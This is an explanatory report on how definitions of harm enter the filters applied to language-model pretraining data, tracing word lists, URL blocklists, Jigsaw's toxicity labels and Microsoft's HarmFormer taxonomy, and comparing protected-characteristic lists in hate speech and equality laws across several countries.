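# Whose definition of harm filters AI pretraining data, and how it should be chosen

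## What pretraining filters are and how a definition of harm enters them

A large language model is a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word. Pretraining is the first and longest phase of that training. Most of the text comes from the public web, which contains racist abuse, pornography, threats and fraud as well as recipes and encyclopedias, and many developers remove part of it before training begins. A pretraining filter is any rule or model that does this, whether it removes whole documents or single sentences.

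Much of what filters remove is useless text, such as spam, menus and strings of symbols. Before filters can remove text for being harmful, someone has to define harm. Some developers write the definition down as a harm taxonomy, a set of categories with definitions and usually a list of the groups that the categories protect. Others never write one down, so outsiders have to infer it from a word list or a set of labelled comments.

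Safety training and moderation are easy to confuse with pretraining filters, but both come later. In safety training, developers teach a model that has already learned from the corpus to decline certain requests. Reflection, the company behind the Beam model, describes its pretraining filter only briefly in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), but it reports that the finished model refuses or steers away from 88.9 percent of harmful requests and complies with 81.5 percent of harmless ones. Moderation happens later still, when a company running a chatbot checks messages as they pass and blocks some of them. A developer can rely on one safeguard and skip another. In *Dolma* (2024), a paper on an open pretraining corpus, Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues reviewed what Meta had published about its Llama 2 model and concluded that Meta had apparently not filtered the pretraining text for toxicity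 and had left the problem to a later training stage. The choice matters because a company can change a moderation rule quickly, but it has to train the model again to add text that was filtered out of the corpus.

Filtering for social harm also differs from filtering for dangerous knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed text related to biological threats, so that a model anyone could download and modify would lack the knowledge altogether. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing material. Such work filters text according to whether it would help somebody build a weapon, so even a courteous textbook can be removed. This report is about hatred, harassment, insult and sexual content, which are judged by what a text does to the people it describes or addresses, and societies differ in that judgment.

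### Where the text comes from and where it drops out

The main source of pretraining data is Common Crawl, an archive that has collected more than 250 billion web pages since 2007. Few developers start from it alone. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how the open project Marin assembled 152 datasets holding 18.7 billion documents. Most of the volume came from a handful of organisations, including Nvidia and the Allen Institute for AI, which had drawn on Common Crawl and similar archives. Marin never received what those organisations had filtered out.

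The first thing a filter can check is a page's web address. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) checked every address before extracting any text. It used a blocklist (a fixed list of words or addresses whose presence causes removal) of 4.6 million domains, and also scored the words inside each address by severity. This takes little compute because the page itself doesn't have to be processed, but it is imprecise. The paper reports that commonly used blocklists included popular blogging platforms. *From Data to Device* (2026), on a German model for mobile phones, still relies on a public address list called UT1, whose categories range from adult sites to malware and fake news.

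Later in the process, a rule or model examines the text itself and keeps or drops the whole document. *FLUX* (2026) criticises this approach for discarding good passages in messy pages; its own pipeline kept 9.7 percent more text than DCLM, an established alternative. Soldaini and colleagues instead split web pages into sentences and deleted only the offending ones.

Harm filters can account for a small part of the text removed from pretraining data. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a later Allen Institute model, describes a pipeline that starts with 252.6 billion web documents. Simple rules on length, symbols, repetition, spam and language, along with a blocklist of spam and adult sites, cut these to 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. The report's account of its web data lists no toxicity classifier (a model that scores text for how harmful or offensive it is). It does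 list a quality classifier, which ranks pages by how closely they resemble text the developers consider good. The lowest-ranked pages are left out of training.

### From a written category to a smaller corpus

Between a definition of harm and a finished corpus lies a chain of choices, and different people make them. Dolma is the best-documented case.

A definition of harm first enters a filter through its categories. Soldaini and colleagues took the categories for Dolma's filter from a public collection of forum comments that Jigsaw, a unit of Google, released in 2017 with the labels "toxic", "severe toxic", "threat", "insult", "obscene" and "identity hate". So the makers of a dataset about online comments set the categories for a filter on general web pages. The Dolma team acknowledged that toxicity has no single definition and that its meaning shifts with the task, the social identities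 of those who build a dataset and the beliefs of those who label it.

Next, annotators choose labels for example comments, and the filter's builders decide how to use those labels. To build a "hate" detector, the Dolma team counted comments with no label or only the "obscene" label as harmless, and all others as hate. A comment labelled only "insult" thus became an example of hate, whether or not it mentioned any group. This data-preparation step substantially changed the definition. Two of the Dolma paper's 36 authors developed the filter.

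Some developers use a word list instead of examples. For C4, a web corpus built for its T5 model, Google used a public list associated with the image company Shutterstock. According to the list's notes, quoted in *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* (2024), the company used it to clean up search suggestions and recommendations, and chose words by asking, "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" That question is sensible for a search box, but Google used the resulting list to limit what a language model could learn from. Other developers write their own lists. *Fietje* (2024), a paper on a small Dutch model, prints a list that was used to remove any document containing even one match. It includes *idioot* and also *zak*, which is an insult but more often means "bag". The paper acknowledges the ambiguity but favours wide coverage, since the project was adding training to an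 existing model and did not need every page.

Engineers use labelled examples to train a classifier to label new text the same way. They may also train it to reproduce another classifier's output. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024) trained a model on 320,000 Jigsaw examples with the stated aim of matching Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity-scoring service, and tested it by measuring its agreement with Perspective's scores on 50,000 web documents. High agreement shows that the new classifier behaves like Perspective, but it does not show whether either is right. If Perspective overlooks a kind of abuse, the test would not count it as an error when the new classifier overlooks it too.

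A classifier gives text a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which text is removed. The Dolma team tried two thresholds. At 0.4 the filters removed between 5.5 and 7.3 percent of the content, and at 0.0004 they removed between 29.1 and 34.9 percent. Small test models trained on the more heavily filtered text generally did better on standard benchmarks, but the team chose 0.4 because the stricter threshold would have left the corpus short of its target size. Benchmark performance and corpus size are both separate from the question of how much hateful text a model should learn from.

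The right threshold also depends on what happens to the text above it. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) ran a safety classifier over part of the Olmo 3 corpus and flagged as harmful the 4.7 percent of documents that scored 3 or more. Its audit found low precision, meaning that many of the flagged documents were harmless. This was acceptable because the documents were kept and a written reflection was attached to each, so a false positive only added an unnecessary reflection. If the same threshold had been used to remove documents, the harmless ones would have been deleted too.

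The text that passes the filters becomes the corpus, which Soldaini and colleagues say is too large to inspect in full. They were surprised to find that their quality, toxicity and duplication filters mostly caught different text, so the amounts removed added up.

Errors can enter at any step, but they differ in kind. Over-removal is the loss of text that the taxonomy, correctly applied, would have kept. It comes from crude lists, poor classifiers and low thresholds, and better engineering can reduce it. An omission is a group or kind of harm that the taxonomy does not name. Even a filter that applies the taxonomy perfectly lets text about that harm or against that group through, so only changing the categories will help.

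### One newspaper report, several filters

Suppose a local newspaper reports that a judge has fined a football supporter for shouting a racial slur at a player. The 600-word report quotes the slur once, in the third paragraph. The newspaper's domain isn't on any blocklist, so the page passes the URL check.

A strict word list removes the entire report because the rule does not distinguish reporting a phrase from endorsing it. Philosophers of language call this the distinction between use and mention. A speaker uses a phrase to attack someone, or mentions it to quote, report or study it. Blocklists can also catch news through words that are not slurs. *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021) gives "violence", "sexual" and "terrorist" as words that appear on common blocklists, and its examples of affected sentences include one reporting that a man had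 called a woman a terrorist. The RefinedWeb team warned that rules like C4's easily catch medical and legal pages. The German phone model's filter is less strict. It measures the proportion of profane words so that an isolated one does not exclude a page, and the court report would very probably pass.

A toxicity classifier gives a less predictable result. If it scores the page as a whole, one ugly sentence among thirty or so may barely change the score. If it works sentence by sentence, as in Dolma, it may delete the sentence with the slur and keep the rest, leaving a trial report that omits the offence. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested how well classifiers distinguish hateful statements from replies that repeat the hateful words to rebut them. Perspective's toxicity score wrongly flagged 20 percent of the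 rebuttals and missed 37 percent of the hateful statements. GPT-4 did better, wrongly flagging 9 percent of the rebuttals and missing 20 percent of the hateful statements. These figures are only a rough guide, because the margins of error are wide and a rebuttal is not a court report. Today's best models would presumably do better still, but developers who must score billions of pages tend to choose small, fast classifiers. The Dolma filters use fastText, which relies largely on the words and short phrases present, so putting a slur in quotation marks does little to change its score.

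The quality filter applies a standard unrelated to harm. Olmo 3's developers trained its classifier to recognize good text using chatbot conversations and posts from a forum where people ask for simple explanations. A court report doesn't resemble either very closely. The developers rank each page against others on the same topic, and in their published example they remove the bottom 40 percent and include the top 5 percent seven times. The newspaper's report could be removed or repeated, whether or not it contains the slur.

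### Eight strategies and a decline in disclosure

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) searched 55 technical reports on English-language models, mostly ones that ranked well on public leaderboards, to learn which of these methods developers use. They sorted what they found into eight strategies. They also ran seven filters on web samples to see whose names disappeared. They define "harmful" as anything that might hurt groups vulnerable to discrimination, whether by portraying them badly or by leaving them out. This is broader than the definitions behind most of the filters they describe.

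Three of the strategies select good text without defining bad text. Under "authoritative sources", developers train only on collections that researchers already trust, as Google did when it trained BERT on Wikipedia and a corpus of books. In "document seeding", developers use an outside signal to choose pages. OpenWebText, for example, gathered links that Reddit users had upvoted at least three times. In "quality-based" filtering, developers compare web pages with a trusted sample and discard those that differ too much, as OpenAI did for GPT-3. A definition of harm can still enter this way, but only as whatever the trusted sample lacks.

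Three more kinds of filter act on unwanted text directly. "Rule-based" filters apply word lists or other fixed rules, and C4 is the best-known case. "URL blacklists" exclude whole sites, as RefinedWeb did. "Toxicity classifiers" score the text itself. The survey's earliest example of these is The Pile, which used an off-the-shelf profanity detector, and Dolma is also in this category.

The last two labels concern who decides more than how they decide. In "human-in-the-loop" strategies, people help while the dataset is being made. The BLOOM project held hackathons at which language communities listed sites worth including, and Google paid crowd-workers to write and label conversations for LaMDA. "Safety policy" covers developers who refer to their own internal rules. Google wrote in its Gemini report that it removed harmful content "based on our policies". For Llama 3, Meta detected toxic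 text without removing it and used the information at a later stage.

Stranisci and Hardmeier also found that disclosure has declined. They say the earliest models ignored the problem, a second generation responded to criticism around 2021 by publishing its filters and data, and recent developers mostly publish neither. This chronology is approximate, since C4, their example of the second generation, predates 2021. But the decline is clear in the reports. Google's Gemma report, for example, has only a short passage about reducing "unwanted or unsafe utterances" with heuristics and classifiers, and names no categories.

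The survey's table lists ten models, including GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2, under "not mentioned". The companies may well have filtered their data without saying so in their reports. But readers of those reports cannot find out which words, labels or thresholds the companies used, or whether anyone wrote a taxonomy.

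## Who wrote the definitions in filters used so far

Most of the people whose definitions of harm ended up in pretraining filters wrote them for other purposes, such as keeping obscenities out of a search box, pornography off a university network or abuse out of newspaper comments. Language model developers later found the resulting lists and labels, which were free to download, and applied them to billions of web pages.

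### A word list for picture searches

C4 was filtered using *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012). Shutterstock, an American stock photo company whose users had submitted billions of keywords, originally used the list to filter search suggestions. The company put it online and invited people to add to it, "particularly in non-English languages". It acknowledged that the choice of words was subjective and varied between cultures, and called the list its "best guess".

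The list has versions for 28 languages and regional varieties, including Klingon. Each version contains only words, with no definitions, severity ratings or protected groups, so a racial slur has the same effect as a word for a sexual act.

C4's word list can reject even pages about evolutionary biology. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) ran several filtering pipelines over pages generated to waste the time of AI companies' web crawlers. The list rejected about half the pages in one collection because they discussed sexual selection, the theory of competition for mates.

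The list is also a poor measure of how much abuse remains. Among the corpora that *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) examined, C4 was the only one with an explicit filter for toxic content. (Stranisci and Hardmeier credit The Pile with a profanity filter too, but the RefinedWeb paper's comparison of corpora lists only a quality classifier for it.) The study found toxic language in 0.01 percent of C4 documents using its own word list, and in 5.75 percent using a classifier. False alarms probably inflate the higher figure, because the classifier needed only one suspicious sentence to flag a document. The lower figure is weak evidence too, because Google had already used a similar list to remove pages. The same word search ranked a collection of academic papers as the most toxic corpus examined.

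Soldaini and colleagues later added C4, which had been filtered with the list, to the web pages they collected for Dolma. The C4 portion of Dolma therefore reflects Shutterstock's choices as well as Jigsaw's. *LDNOOBW V2*, a successor to the list, says that nobody maintains the original any more. It merges the original with other profanity lists to reach more than 50,000 words in 75 languages, and its compilers are still asking native speakers to check them.

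### A university's list of web addresses

The address blocklist in RefinedWeb comes from Fabrice Prigent, who maintains it at the Université Toulouse Capitole in France. He describes the files as contributions to squidGuard, a program that network administrators use to block websites. Some categories make sense only on a campus, such as sites for cheating in exams and radio stations, the latter included "to prevent radio listening". Prigent built the adult category from an automated search tool, outside databases, his own additions and those of 16 other contributors, some of them outside France. It held about 2 million domains in January 2020. Université Toulouse Capitole's *UT1 Blacklists* (2017), a copy on the code-sharing site GitHub, later showed 4.6 million entries.

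Very little of the Toulouse list covers hate. Hate sites fall under *agressif*, a category that Prigent describes only as aggressive sites, such as xenophobic ones. The GitHub copy of the list has 394 entries in this category. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* used a version with 390, fewer than one in ten thousand of the addresses it took from the list. The paper describes the category as "hate, racism, etc". Neither the paper nor Prigent gives a test for deciding which sites belong in it.

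The RefinedWeb team checked the list for mistakes. The list matched 0.73 percent of a sample of 832 million pages, and the team manually inspected every address with more than 4,000 matches. They found fewer than a hundred wrongly blocked domains, but these accounted for a significant portion of the matches. Focusing on large sites was a sensible use of time, but a small site that Toulouse had listed by mistake would have stayed blocked.

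Other developers have to make their own selection from the full list, because it contains many sites that few people would call harmful, including 4,574 press sites and 28 cooking sites. It also lists 20 sex education sites because filters can mistake them for pornography. *FLUX* rejects any domain that appears in any of the blocklist's categories before examining the page, which removed 0.26 percent of its text. The German phone model described earlier also uses the list. It is less certain whether two larger corpora do. *Anti-AI in the Wild* reports that DCLM-baseline applies RefinedWeb's heuristics and that FineWeb runs a URL filter, but this doesn't prove that either uses the same blocklist.

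RefinedWeb's developers chose to filter pages by web address partly because they feared that a classifier reading the pages would remove too much text from minorities. They still used a classifier indirectly when they wrote their own list of suspicious words for web addresses, cross-checking the list against pages that ToxicBERT had scored as unusually toxic. ToxicBERT comes from the makers of Detoxify, an open classifier trained on comments from Jigsaw.

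### Jigsaw's comments and the Perspective service

Jigsaw developed Perspective, its free toxicity-scoring service, with Google's Counter Abuse Technology team. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (2026), Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues trace it to an earlier collaboration with Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia. Perspective launched in 2017, and publishers such as *The New York Times* and Vox Media built it into their comment systems. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective and found that 29 used it to filter training data.

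Jigsaw's definition, quoted by Hartmann and colleagues, calls a comment toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably drive others away. That matters to a newspaper that wants readers to keep talking. The definition fits web pages poorly, because most are not discussions that a reader could be driven out of. It also concerns manners more than hatred. An essay can argue politely that some ethnic group is inferior, and a furious complaint about a parking fine can be rude without being hateful.

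Even for comments, Hartmann and colleagues doubt that toxicity drives people away. They cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there, which suggests that toxicity keeps some readers engaged. They also found that Jigsaw had used two definitions of toxicity. Its public definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but its instructions let raters label a comment toxic for either reason. Perspective learned the broader definition because it was trained on the raters' labels.

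Little is known about those raters. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023) reports that between three and ten crowdworkers labelled each of millions of comments, including some from *The New York Times*. Hartmann and colleagues found no documentation of who the raters were. The two papers also give different accounts of what a score means. According to the first, a score of 0.6 means that 6 of 10 raters called a comment toxic. Hartmann and colleagues say that Jigsaw scaled the scores against a collection in which half the comments were toxic, so a score does not measure agreement among raters, severity or how common such comments are. If they are right, a developer has no simple way to explain what a threshold of 0.7 means.

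Jigsaw also retrained the model without numbering the versions. When other researchers rescored a well-known set of test prompts, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 from non-toxic to toxic, reducing the number of toxic prompts by 49 percent. Two developers who used the same service and threshold in different years could therefore have applied quite different definitions of harm.

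It is hard to establish which large models were trained on data filtered with Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues say that Google and DeepMind report filtering with it, but the two papers they cite are research experiments, which don't show what went into a commercial product. Stranisci and Hardmeier name Gemini and Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, as models that used Perspective during training. But the RefinedWeb team's comparison lists a different content filter for Gopher's web data, SafeSearch, which Google built to hide explicit search results.

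Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day and offers no help with migration. The company says it is closing the service because AI has advanced and demand for a standalone tool has fallen. Hartmann and colleagues have saved the service's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text and asked Jigsaw to release the models and the annotation guidelines.

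Jigsaw's definition will outlast the service because the company also published labelled comments, including about 2 million from a platform called Civil Comments. Detoxify was trained on data from three Jigsaw competitions, and its documentation warns that it scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". Nvidia used two of Jigsaw's comment collections to train the imitation of Perspective described earlier. Once Perspective shuts down, nobody will be able to compare its scores with the imitation's on new text.

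Besides the "hate" classifier, Dolma's developers used the 2017 comments to train one for sexual or otherwise "NSFW" (not safe for work) text. They planned stricter thresholds for future versions. The Allen Institute seems to have loosened its filtering instead, since *Olmo 3* lists no toxicity classifier for its web data.

### HarmFormer, a definition written for web pages

In *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025), Mendu, Yenala and colleagues at Microsoft set out to replace these borrowed definitions. They objected that existing tools judged short passages and labelled them either safe or toxic, so a medical article on suicide prevention could fail because it mentioned self-harm.

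Their taxonomy has five categories: hate and violence, ideological harm, sexual content, illegal activities and self-inflicted harm. Each page is labelled safe, topical or toxic in every category, so an article on online extremism might be topical for hate and safe for sexual content. A safe page has nothing to do with the harm. A topical page discusses it, such as a history of riots or a guide to treating eating disorders, and the filter should keep it. A toxic page promotes the harm or helps someone carry it out. The taxonomy therefore distinguishes use from mention, which Jigsaw's labels and Shutterstock's list do not.

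Some of the definitions are hard to apply. Toxic ideological harm includes political radicalisation, "pseudoscientific indoctrination" and the "malicious dissemination of health disinformation". A classifier has only the page as input, and the page may not show whether its writer was malicious. The paper's example of a toxic page in this category is a Reddit thread that, judging by its address, asks a crude question about conservatives. The question is insulting, but it isn't obviously disinformation or an attempt to radicalise anyone.

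People labelled very few of the pages. The researchers first gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, deliberately broad instructions, and it picked out about 50,000 possibly harmful pages from a million. From these and some unrelated pages, they assembled a set of 491 for checking. Two in-house experts, each with more than five years' experience of such content, labelled the set independently and then discussed their disagreements. Their agreement was 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, which is respectable for this kind of judgment. But both experts worked for the same company, so the figure doesn't show whether people elsewhere would agree with them.

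The researchers then wrote a more precise prompt for GPT-4o and had it label 3 million pages, a million each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. They used 258,000 of these, leaving out most of the safe ones, to train and test HarmFormer, a small model with 149 million parameters. It can process far more text than GPT-4o for the same money. It reads up to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each page.

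HarmFormer's overall results look good, with an F1 score of 0.85 for detecting toxic pages. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged pages that are toxic) with recall (the share of toxic pages that the model flags), and a perfect score is 1. The results vary a lot between categories.

| Category | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Self-inflicted harm | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
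| Illegal activities | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Ideological harm | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Hate and violence | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.51 |

The model detects pornography well but does badly on hate and violence. It misses more than half of the toxic pages in that category, and about four in ten of the pages it flags there are not toxic. It does only somewhat better on ideological harm, where it scores 0.61.

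Those figures also take GPT-4o's labels as correct. Measured against the two experts, GPT-4o itself scored only 0.67 for hate and violence and 0.67 for ideological harm, so HarmFormer imperfectly reproduces labels that were themselves imperfect. When the researchers gave the same prompt to other models, the overall score fell from 0.83 with GPT-4o to 0.64 with Gemini 2 Flash and 0.35 with Gemma 2. They had expected a drop because they tuned the prompt for GPT-4o, and newer models would probably follow it better. Still, the definition of harm depended in large part on how one OpenAI model interpreted the written taxonomy.

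Most of the false alarms were "reporting" pages, which relay one party's hateful statement about another without endorsing it. GPT-4o also misclassified these pages, and HarmFormer learned the error from it. The court report about the football supporter is this type of page. The taxonomy's "topical" label fits it, but the classifier might well remove it anyway.

The 3 million labels also provide a rough check on the Shutterstock list, which the researchers say both C4 and FineWeb used. GPT-4o found toxic sexual content on 2.2 percent of Common Crawl pages and 0.5 percent of C4 pages. For hate and violence, the figures were 0.2 percent for Common Crawl and 0.3 percent for C4. C4 leaves out many pages for other reasons, so the comparison can't isolate the list's effect, but the pattern is what one would expect from a list designed to keep sexual content out of image searches.

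HarmFormer works only in English, and Mendu and colleagues acknowledge that it does not account for offences specific to one culture. Their example is a page recommending head massages, which could offend people who consider the head sacred. When they published, they had not yet trained a language model on text filtered with HarmFormer.

### What developers disclose

Microsoft published enough about HarmFormer for outsiders to find these faults, but developers of commercial models rarely publish that much about their filters. The broadest evidence is Stranisci and Hardmeier's survey. The newest reports it covers date from late 2024, so it is a poor guide to the models companies sell today.

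In the most informative sentence of its short passage on Gemma, Google describes using "both heuristics and model-based classifiers to remove harmful or low-quality content". The sentence doesn't identify who labelled the classifiers' examples, and because it groups "harmful" with "low-quality", readers can't tell how much text Google removed for either reason. For Gemini, Google cited its own policies.

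The survey lists Alibaba's Qwen among the models whose developers used a toxicity classifier. Developers in China also have to consider a national standard for training data, so a company's taxonomy may not be the only definition that shapes their filters. The survey's "not mentioned" entries, which include OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude and DeepSeek-V3, reflect only the reports Stranisci and Hardmeier read. A company may have described its filters in another document, such as the system cards (safety reports) that accompany many releases.

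Open projects disclose much more, but their definitions can still be hard to find. *Olmo 3* comes with its training data and the recipes for assembling it, and its developers count Marin and the Swiss model Apertus as similarly open. In his overview of Marin, Held explains that the project records where it obtained each dataset and, where possible, the exact version. His summary of the pipeline covers removing duplicates and benchmark answers, then sorting documents by topic and quality, but does not mention a harm filter of Marin's own. To learn how Marin defines harm, a reader would have to look up the filters that its suppliers applied to each dataset, which is laborious but, unlike with Gemini, possible.

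### How much comes from American platforms

Reddit's bans, volunteer moderators and voters all helped decide which of the site's text went into Dolma. Soldaini and colleagues excluded 26,123 Reddit forums by merging several lists of forums the site had banned and adding any forum where users had tagged more than 10 percent of posts as unsuitable for work. They also dropped posts that moderators had removed and comments with fewer than three votes. But Reddit supplies only about 3 percent of Dolma's text, so this case doesn't show that pretraining filters in general have inherited the moderation rules of American internet platforms.

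The link through Jigsaw is also well documented. Jigsaw, an American company, built Perspective, a tool for moderating comments, and the Allen Institute and Nvidia trained pretraining filters on its data. But the claim that the labels express American attitudes is an inference from the company's nationality and the newspapers it worked with, because nobody outside Jigsaw knows where the raters lived. Hartmann and colleagues place Perspective's launch in the context of a 2017 German law that required platforms to remove clearly illegal content, which pushed companies towards automated moderation. Some of the demand for such tools was therefore European.

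Other filters fit the claim less well. Shutterstock is American, but it was cleaning up its own search suggestions and had no community to moderate. SafeSearch also comes from search. The Toulouse list is French, and one of the categories RefinedWeb took from it is gambling sites regulated in France. Mendu and colleagues say their definition of toxic material follows established frameworks, and they cite Llama Guard, a Meta model that checks chatbot conversations. This is a documented link to an American company's safety rules, but those rules are for chatbots, not social media. Using GPT-4o for the labelling may also have brought in OpenAI's content rules, but the paper contains no evidence either way.

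The claim can't be tested for the large commercial models. Google's search engine, video platform and advertising business each have their own content rules, and the Gemini report does not identify which of these rules, if any, governed the training data.

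## Which groups the lists protect, in law and in industry

Before a classifier can learn to detect hatred of a group, someone has to decide which groups count. Jigsaw's "identity hate" label and Microsoft's "hate and violence" category both depend on such a decision. Legislatures have been listing protected groups since at least the 1960s, and technology companies have borrowed much of their vocabulary, often without the distinctions that lawmakers attach to it.

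A trait, such as race or religion, is a protected characteristic if a law or policy forbids attacking people or treating them worse because of it. Most laws protect everyone targeted because of the trait, whichever group they belong to. The UK's *Equality Act 2010*, for instance, protects men as well as women from sex discrimination, and people with no religion as well as religious people.

### Equal treatment, hate crime and hate speech

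Laws use these traits for three purposes, and the list differs by purpose. Equal-treatment law governs employers, landlords, schools and public bodies. It applies, for example, when a landlord turns away a tenant because of her religion. Hate crime law deals with acts that are already crimes, such as assault, and allows a heavier punishment when the offender was hostile to the victim's race or another listed trait. Hate speech law makes some kinds of expression an offence.

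In England and Wales, equality law protects more groups than the law against stirring up hatred. The *Equality Act* has nine protected characteristics: race, sex, age, disability, sexual orientation, religion or belief, gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity, and being married or in a civil partnership. The stirring-up offences in the *Public Order Act 1986* cover three, according to College of Policing guidance: race, religion and sexual orientation. These offences covered only race until October 2007, when religion was added, and sexual orientation followed in March 2010. An employer who sacks someone for being disabled therefore breaks equality law, but someone who publishes a pamphlet urging readers to hate disabled people doesn't commit a stirring-up offence, although other laws might apply.

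The hate crime list falls between the two, and Parliament has just changed it. Craig Smith, a law lecturer at the University of Salford, explains the earlier law in *The overlooked hate crime reform in Crime & Policing Act*. Only hostility based on race or religion could turn an assault into a separate, more serious "aggravated" offence, while hostility based on disability, sexual orientation or transgender identity counted only at sentencing. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* treats all five equally. It also adds hostility related to sex, but only for assault, criminal damage, harassment and some public order offences. The Act received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, but this section did not come into force that day. Smith notes that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended in 2021 against including sex.

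According to the Scottish Government, Scotland's offence of stirring up hatred covers age, disability, religion, sexual orientation, transgender identity and variations in sex characteristics. A separate provision covers race. From 5 April 2027, *The Hate Crime and Public Order (Scotland) Act 2021 (Characteristic of Sex)* (2026), a set of regulations, will add sex to both the stirring-up offence and the list used for hate crimes. A developer who wanted a filter to follow "UK law" on hate speech would then have to choose between three traits and Scotland's eight.

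Similar lists can differ by a single trait. The Parliament of Canada's *Combatting Hate Act* (2026) created a hate crime offence covering hatred based on race, national or ethnic origin, language, colour, religion, sex, age, disability, sexual orientation, and gender identity or expression. Canada's offence of promoting hatred protects an "identifiable group", which the Criminal Code defines by the same traits except language. Someone who beats up a stranger for speaking French may therefore commit a hate crime, but urging others to hate French speakers counts as promoting hatred only if the words also target a listed trait such as ethnic origin. The new offence came into force on 18 July, the date announced in the Department of Justice Canada's *Canada's stronger hate crime protections become law* (2026).

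One Australian law uses two lists of protected attributes. The government drafted it after gunmen killed 15 people at a Hanukkah celebration on Bondi Beach in December 2025. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Combatting Antisemitism, Hate and Extremism (Criminal and Migration Laws) Act 2026*, the higher penalties for advocating or threatening violence cover ten attributes, including political opinion. But the new rule requiring courts to treat hatred as a reason for a heavier sentence covers only race, nationality and ethnic origin. An earlier draft had also defined "hate crime" by race and national or ethnic origin alone. The Parliamentary Library's *Exposure Draft Legislation* (2026), a briefing for members of parliament, objected that this arguably played down crimes against people targeted for their religion, disability, sexual orientation or gender identity.

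### Open and closed lists

A closed list protects only the characteristics it names. An open list adds a phrase such as "or other status", so it can also cover traits that its drafters did not think of or could not agree on. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), a 1966 United Nations treaty, has both. Article 26 bans discrimination "on any ground such as" race, sex, religion or political opinion, as quoted in the Carter Center's collection of election standards. Article 20(2), on incitement, names only national, racial and religious hatred.

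Courts can extend a closed list by interpreting the words already in it. In 1983 Britain's highest court ruled that Sikhs were an ethnic group and so were covered by the law on race. As a result, British law on stirring up hatred protected Sikhs and Jews for years before it protected Muslims or Christians. Brazil's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the country's racism law would also apply to homophobia and transphobia until Congress passed a law against them.

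An open list, such as one ending in "or other status", depends even more on interpretation. When someone argues in court that an unlisted trait deserves protection, a judge hears both sides and gives reasons that later courts can follow or reject. A developer who copies that phrase into a harm taxonomy leaves the decision to annotators or to the model that labels the data.

The table below compares lists in four international instruments and ten countries. The instruments are the ICCPR, the UN convention against racial discrimination (ICERD), a 2008 EU Framework Decision that sets a minimum for criminal laws on racist and xenophobic speech, and a non-binding recommendation from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states. For each country, the middle column shows the list in a constitution or a major equality law, and the right-hand column shows the list in a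 central law on hateful or inciting speech. Most countries have further lists elsewhere.

| Instrument or country | Equal treatment | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| ICCPR (1966) | Open: race, colour, national or social origin, birth, property, sex, language, religion, political or other opinion (Article 26) | Closed: nationality, race, religion (Article 20(2)) |
| ICERD (1965) | Closed: race, colour, descent, national or ethnic origin (Article 1) | Closed: race, colour, ethnic origin (Article 4) |
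| EU Framework Decision (2008) | Outside its subject | Closed: race, colour, religion, descent, national or ethnic origin |
| Council of Europe CM/Rec(2022)16 | Outside its subject | Open: race, colour, language, religion, nationality, national or ethnic origin, age, disability, sex, gender identity, sexual orientation |
| Canada | Open: race, national or ethnic origin, colour, religion, sex, age, disability (Charter of Rights) | Closed: race, colour, religion, national or ethnic origin, age, sex, sexual orientation, gender identity or expression, disability |
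| Germany | Closed: sex, parentage, race, language, homeland and origin, faith, religious or political opinions, disability (Basic Law) | Open: national, racial, religious and ethnic groups, and other "sections of the population" |
| UK | Closed: the nine characteristics of the *Equality Act 2010* | Closed: race, religion, sexual orientation (England and Wales) |
| France | Closed: more than 20 grounds, including political opinions, economic vulnerability, place of residence and physical appearance (Penal Code) | Closed: origin, ethnicity, nation, race, religion, sex, sexual orientation, gender identity, disability |
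| India | Closed: religion, race, caste, sex, place of birth (Constitution) | Open: religion, race, place of birth, residence, language, caste, community |
| South Africa | Open: race, gender, sex, pregnancy, marital status, ethnic or social origin, colour, sexual orientation, age, disability, religion, conscience, belief, culture, language, birth (Constitution) | Closed: race, ethnicity, gender, religion (the Constitution's exception to free speech) |
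| Brazil | Open: origin, race, sex, colour, age (Constitution) | Closed: race, colour, ethnicity, religion, national origin, enlarged by the 2019 ruling |
| Australia | Closed: a long list in employment law, including religion, political opinion and social origin | Closed: race, nationality, national or ethnic origin, religion, political opinion, disability, sex, sexual orientation, gender identity, intersex status (advocating or threatening violence only) |
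| Japan | Race, creed, sex, social status, family origin (Constitution); closed in wording, but courts treat these as examples | Closed: people of foreign origin and their descendants who live lawfully in Japan |
| United States | Closed: race, colour, religion, sex, national origin (federal employment law) | No federal hate speech list. Hate crime law is closed: race, colour, religion, national origin, gender, sexual orientation, gender identity, disability |

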